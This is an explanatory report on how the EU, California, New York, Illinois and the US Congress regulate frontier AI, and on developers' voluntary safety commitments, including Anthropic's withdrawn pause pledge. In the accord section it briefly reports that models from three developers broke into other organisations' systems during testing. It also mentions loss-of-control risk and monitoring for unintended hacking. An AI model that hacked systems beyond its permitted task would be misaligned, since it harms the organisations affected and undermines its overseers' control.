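# How legislatures set transparency and safety standards for frontier AI

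## What is frontier AI, and how can a legislature regulate it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These models can write software, answer scientific questions, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) enacted laws that cover such models, and members of the US Congress introduced a federal bill. Broadly, the EU and state laws let developers decide whether to release a model. They require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong and, in some places, to let outsiders check their work.

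### Models and training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, which the statutes call model weights, that determine how an input, such as a question or a page of code, becomes an output. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Chatbots and coding assistants are products built on top of models, and one model can be used in thousands of products.

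Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces a general range of outputs and can adapt to many different tasks. California's definition is the same in substance, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

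Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number per second. A chip that performed a quadrillion (10^15) operations every second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26. Ten thousand such chips, running together nonstop, would take just under four months. Training on this scale requires a data centre and a great deal of money, so few companies reach the threshold.

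Under the New York and California definitions, the count of training operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model above the threshold, although the original run alone would not. The count excludes the operations that a finished model uses to answer customers.

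Compute is a practical measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the finished model can do. But it tracks danger only indirectly, because a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would therefore have an official in the Department of Commerce review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, and set it where it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from models that do not. The official could only raise the threshold, even though gains in efficiency, taken alone, are a reason to lower it. California's legislators acknowledged a related weakness in their findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).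 They accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

### Developing, deploying and using a model internally

Rules for ordinary products mostly apply once the product reaches the market. Some duties in frontier AI laws begin earlier, so it matters legally when a company "develops" or "deploys" a model.

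In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Offering a paid chatbot and releasing the weights for anyone to download both count as deployment. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends this exclusion to research. Internal use means that the developer uses the model within the company, whether or not it later releases the model publicly.

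Suppose a company starts training a model in January. Its engineers begin writing code with the model in April, an outside laboratory tests it for dangerous knowledge of biology in June, and paying customers get access in August. Under New York's definition, the model is not deployed until August. If every duty depended on deployment, the law would not cover the first seven months, when thieves could steal the weights or the operators could lose control of the model. New York's lawmakers therefore defined catastrophic risk to include risk from development, storage and use, and they required the largest developers to assess internal use as well.

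Lawmakers in Washington may soon pay more attention to how developers use AI internally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A developer can do this work without deploying anything.

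### Why these models get their own rules

Most of the EU AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for. The law firm Kennedys describes a series of tiers, from outright prohibitions to strict requirements for high-risk systems to lighter transparency duties, with a separate chapter for general-purpose models. A rule about recruitment software applies to the firms that supply and use that software. The rule is a poor fit for the developer of the underlying model, because hospitals, banks and programmers may also use the same model in ways the developer did not plan.

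Lawmakers also give reasons specific to frontier AI, including the small number of companies involved. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, praised it for sparing start-ups and "focusing only on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. New York's law has a similar reach. A business that buys an ordinary AI application does not automatically take on a developer's duties, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

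The possible harms are also much larger. In US legislation, "catastrophic risk" broadly means the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Compensation is a weak remedy for harm on that scale, so legislators have looked for ways to act beforehand.

Acting beforehand requires information, and companies hold most of it. A car regulator can buy a car and crash it, but an AI regulator has no equivalent way to test an unreleased model. Even after release, the developer keeps the training records, internal test results and known failures. The findings attached to New York's RAISE Act rely heavily on this point. Legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks, their written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks, an industry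 practice. But they found that not every developer gave consistent and sufficient information, and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised. That reasoning explains why transparency is so prominent in these laws, but it does not show that transparency is enough. Legislators in both California and New York also found that collective safety will depend in part on the care developers take.

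### Five tools

The mildest tool is to encourage voluntary commitments. A government can ask companies to promise certain tests or publications, or offer them a scheme to join. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) mentions one example, a June 2026 White House executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share certain models with the federal government before public release. Statutes can also encourage voluntary action. The Illinois act, for example, encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents that involve models below the frontier threshold. Governments can obtain voluntary commitments quickly and without a legislative majority, but a company can usually drop or reinterpret one without breaking the law.

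Making a duty law removes that freedom. The state laws mostly attach legal consequences to practices that the leading companies had already adopted. A large frontier developer in New York must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, so a developer that breaches its own framework also breaches state law. The developer still chooses much of the content. To prescribe the content itself, a legislature would have to settle technical questions in a text that only another act can change.

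A legislature can get around that difficulty by setting the aim and delegating the details to an expert agency, which can revise them later without a new vote. The FRONTIER Act delegates more than the state laws do. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce official would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing the private bodies that would assess the biggest developers. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements. The drawback of delegation is that members vote before they know what the rules will contain, and the result depends on whether the agency can hire people who understand the models.

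Legislatures can also rely on codes and technical standards that other people write. The main example is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter as independent experts at the European Commission's request. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that adheres to the Code complies with the AI Act, and signatories will face less paperwork than companies that prove compliance in other ways. New York and Illinois use outside standards more loosely. Their laws require a large frontier developer to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but do not specify which ones.

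Finally, legislators can question companies in hearings or through written inquiries, and Congress can back its requests with subpoenas. This requires no new law and can supply evidence for one. California's legislators cited testimony from their own hearings among the grounds for SB 53. After the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats and outside groups had signalled an oversight agenda that included AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. However, a hearing produces answers only to the questions that members think to ask, and it does not oblige a company to keep reporting afterwards.

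### From a broad duty to a two-day deadline

The EU's rule on serious incidents shows how a statute and a code work together. The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". This standard applies to every kind of serious incident, and the Act does not specify a number of days.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to set up processes and set aside resources for tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. The firm stresses that companies must prepare before any incident, because the relevant information is scattered and easily lost or overwritten. The Code's reporting deadlines vary with the harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), if a model has caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,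 or the company reasonably suspects that it has, the company must report within two days of becoming aware.

Suppose a fault in a grid operator's software cuts power to a city, and by noon on Monday the provider of the underlying model has good reason to suspect its model. If the provider signed the Code, it has until noon on Wednesday to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A provider that never signed must still report under the Act, and if it does so on Friday, it will have to argue that four days was not an undue delay.

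New York's legislators instead wrote a 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents into the statute. The limit binds every frontier developer the law covers, without requiring them to sign anything, but the legislature will probably have to amend the act if 72 hours proves too long or too short.

### Where the main instruments stand

Some of these texts already bind companies, others do not yet, and the federal bill may never do so. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

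| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024 | Binding EU regulation | In force: duties since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act | In use |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding state law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
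| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | Binding state law from its effective date | Enacted, not yet in force; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Binding state law from its effective date | Enacted, not yet in force; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | Binding national law | In force since 22 January 2026 |
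| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026 | None: a bill | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |

California's is thus the only one of the three state laws whose duties already apply to developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists filing a disclosure statement and protecting whistleblowers among the Illinois duties that begin in 2027, with the heavier duties following a year later. The same law firm argues that the three states have in effect already set a national standard, because the developers of frontier models operate in all of them.

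The federal bill is less settled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no action since. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with California Republican Jay Obernolte, published a section-by-section outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still to come, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The July bill is therefore the only complete text, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it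 first.

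## What have developers promised without a law, and have they kept to it?

Since 2023, leading AI developers have agreed to four main sets of voluntary terms with governments: commitments to the Biden White House, further commitments at a summit in Seoul, a scheme for federal review of models before release, and a one-page accord with President Trump. None of the four carries a penalty of its own. Researchers have graded companies on the first two and found that the companies differed widely and that some promises were too vague to check. The review scheme is confidential, and the accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026.

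### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company behind the frontier could have signed it without ever building a model it covered. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

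Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 signatories. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

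| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Internal and outside testing for a list of risks, from biological weapons to self-replication | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchanges with other companies and governments about risks and dangerous capabilities | 53% |
| Model weight security | Secure storage, limits on staff access, detection of insider threats | 23% |
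| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Ways to identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Accounts of capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Safety research, privacy, child protection, stronger trust and safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education | 35% |

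OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, and the mean was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

The watermarking score is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also serves as marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the list.

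Model weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, whether using the 17% in Wang and colleagues' summary or the 22.9% in their results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which has zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed scores.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so it does not prove that the company broke it. This limitation matters most for security, where companies have good reason to keep their precautions secret. Some of the points are also generous, because the researchers credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

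The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because there is no record of what they would have done otherwise. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The White House set no penalty for breaking the pledges. A law firm's article, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them anyway. The FTC can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and breaking a public promise may count as one. But it would first have to show what the company had promised, which is hard when the wording is as vague as "protecting children".

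### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and the number later rose to 20. The group was more international than the group that made the White House commitments. It included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China, as well as the large American developers.

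The Seoul text is also closer to the later statutes because it centres on safety frameworks. It drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

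The Seoul signatories also promised to publish their frameworks, a promise anyone can check. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai), had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). As with the White House commitments, no penalty followed.

It was often hard to hold the other companies to what they had published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the organisation SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in a young field. Their more serious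 complaint is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

The researchers graded each company's written framework rather than its conduct, so a careless company with a well-written framework would score higher than a careful one with a thin framework. The scores also depend on how much weight the researchers gave each criterion.

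If a framework promises "appropriate" security for a dangerous model, an outside reviewer can hardly find the company in breach, because almost any precaution might be appropriate. If the company had instead promised that two named managers would approve every download of the weights, the reviewer could check the log. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes turning broad commitments into specific controls in this way, a practice already common in finance.

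### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Companies can change the safety commitments they make voluntarily. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

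Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

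Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old trigger with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the update as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may therefore learn more about how the company makes decisions, but they have less assurance about what it will do.

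The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the change as a broken commitment. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that gives its author's personal views and not Anthropic's, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that outsiders could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

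By that account, Anthropic followed its own rules. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing has downsides, and Anthropic withdrew this one because of the downsides of pausing while other developers continued. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul text, which Anthropic had signed and which includes not developing a model at all as a last resort. But each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, so a company can change its policy and still claim to honour the commitment.

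Developers can easily revise their frameworks, and they do so routinely. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three further updates to its framework, bringing it to version 3.3. State laws only partly address this problem, since developers still write the frameworks that bind them.

### Federal review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. A month earlier, according to the consultancy EY, several leading developers had made access agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access before release, but it creates no licensing or permit system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The access period is up to 30 days, while an earlier draft had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump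 signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks before he signed the order, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony out of concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported.

Federal agencies had 60 days to design the review. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the design, which the administration did not plan to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it using press reports and people familiar with the process. The review reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either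 condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

During the review, officials would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit access by the developer's employees. That could restrict internal use, which many other proposals do not address. The scheme does not appear to cover models with openly released weights, including the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

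Outsiders cannot examine the arrangement that lets the government examine the model. If a company released a powerful model without a review, the public could not tell whether the company had departed from the terms or the model had never qualified. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected to the scheme, the subject of Nolan's newsletter, on different grounds. He called it a "de facto licensing regime" that officials were devising behind closed doors. If he is right, companies may find a review hard to refuse, even though no law requires one.

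### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. All three signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

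The accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator should independently assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

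The company thus organises its own checks, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports two objections. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that companies could define safety on their own terms, and Luiza Jarovsky, a governance specialist, said that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". There are also no rules for the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor, who has an obvious stake in the question, calls for such rules because careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones.

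A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compared the accord with the agreements that committee negotiates, which must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. This reading is a little too strict, because in the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies also state that they are "committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

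The promises became easier to check on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the auditor can see enough to find a serious problem.

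### The case for and against relying on promises

The accord's signatories have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require audits. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary commitments also let companies try different ways of meeting them, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems.

Voluntary commitments can also provide a basis for legislation. GovAI describes company frameworks such as Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The leading developers could hardly call practices they already follow unworkable. OpenAI likewise counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal system in its June 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*.

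The main objection is that a company faces no penalty if it declines to sign, carries out only part of a promise or claims compliance without evidence. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can create the impression of significant action when nothing has changed. It may also reduce pressure for a law. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, called the accord an agreement "not to be regulated". Its signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

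Competition makes a safety promise hard to keep even for a company that means it, because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its pledge, but it is also an argument for a rule that binds every developer. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulatory input, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

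Companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. It also warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. If a statute set the same standards, rivals would not have to agree on them privately.

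## How did the first binding laws pass, and what was removed on the way?

The EU adopted the first binding rules for frontier models in 2024, after three member governments had tried to replace them with self-regulation. California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. The laws in California and New York are milder than earlier bills. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and New York's governor signed a bill only after legislators agreed to remove a similar ban. Both states also dropped a proposed requirement for yearly outside audits, but Illinois enacted one.

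### The EU dispute over foundation models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models. The Parliament then had to agree on a common text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

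In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. For the models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. France and Germany had national companies to protect: Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer. Both companies lobbied against rules on models, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Supporters of the Parliament's position answered that a small firm building a product on someone else's model cannot fix the model, so the model's developer should bear part of the responsibility.

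Negotiators settled on two tiers of rules on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test and secure the models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The three governments failed to keep binding rules out of the Act, but the stricter tier started at 10^25 training operations, which very few models had reached in 2023. Developers could rely on a code of practice to show compliance, which left much of the detail undecided when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

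### Writing and signing the Code of Practice

Independent experts began drafting the Code in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. They published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The first draft required signatories to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third made this optional. The final version lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

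By early August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral had lobbied against binding rules on models less than two years before it signed this detailed code under those rules. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

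### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm". That term included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed such a risk, or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. Before training started, the developer had to be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control.

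Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety framework, whether the developer followed it, and how the framework compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The state attorney general could have sought a penalty if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model with $200 million of training compute. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was harmed.

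Legislators made the bill stricter in one respect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2028, and the final text required them from 2026.

Anthropic supported the bill's purpose but wanted a different kind of law. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) proposed that every company spending more than $100 million to train a model should publish a safety framework, whose content the company would decide. Before a catastrophe, the state would act only if a company had no framework, failed to implement it, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers differ from laptop manufacturers, whom courts rightly would not blame for an attack planned on their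 machines, because developers can train a model to avoid destructive behaviour. It described safety frameworks as "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules might lock in poor practices.

The bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August with some of these changes. It no longer created a Frontier Model Division, the new state agency to which Anthropic had objected, and it limited the penalties that could be imposed before harm occurred. But it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people handling the incident. The bill also still required data-centre operators to check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a second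 letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, remained opposed and told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that Congress should set the rules. The legislature nevertheless passed the bill at the end of August.

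Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

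### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In their final report, in June 2025, the experts favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and recommended third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the report's statement that both transparency and "independent risk assessment" are essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare.

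Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed most of this advice, but the final version had no audit requirement. It also left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its bar on dangerous releases. Large developers instead had to publish and follow their own safety framework. They had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested a year earlier. Penalties could not exceed $1 million per violation. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) attributes significant changes in the bill to pressure from wealthy AI developers. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

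SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's most prominent objection to SB 1047, which concerned the choice of models it covered. Like SB 1047, the new law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small developers of specialised models still escape them, and its threshold takes no account of where customers use a model. Newsom's worry about strict standards for basic functions applies less to a law that mainly requires disclosure, but the choice of models still cannot explain why he accepted the second bill. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers.

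### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill lost some of its strongest provisions before it reached the governor. Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangerous activity. It capped penalties at 5% of a developer's total spending on training compute for a first violation and 15% for later ones. By the time both houses passed the bill on 12 June, legislators had removed the audits and employee protections and replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

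The June text still had a general safety duty. The New York State Senate's version from that month required a large developer to put appropriate safeguards in place and prohibited it from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That version defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law, so the prohibition could have applied before any customer had access.

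The legislature sent the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul in December. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it, a procedure known as a chapter amendment. City & State New York reported that Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which said that the June bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

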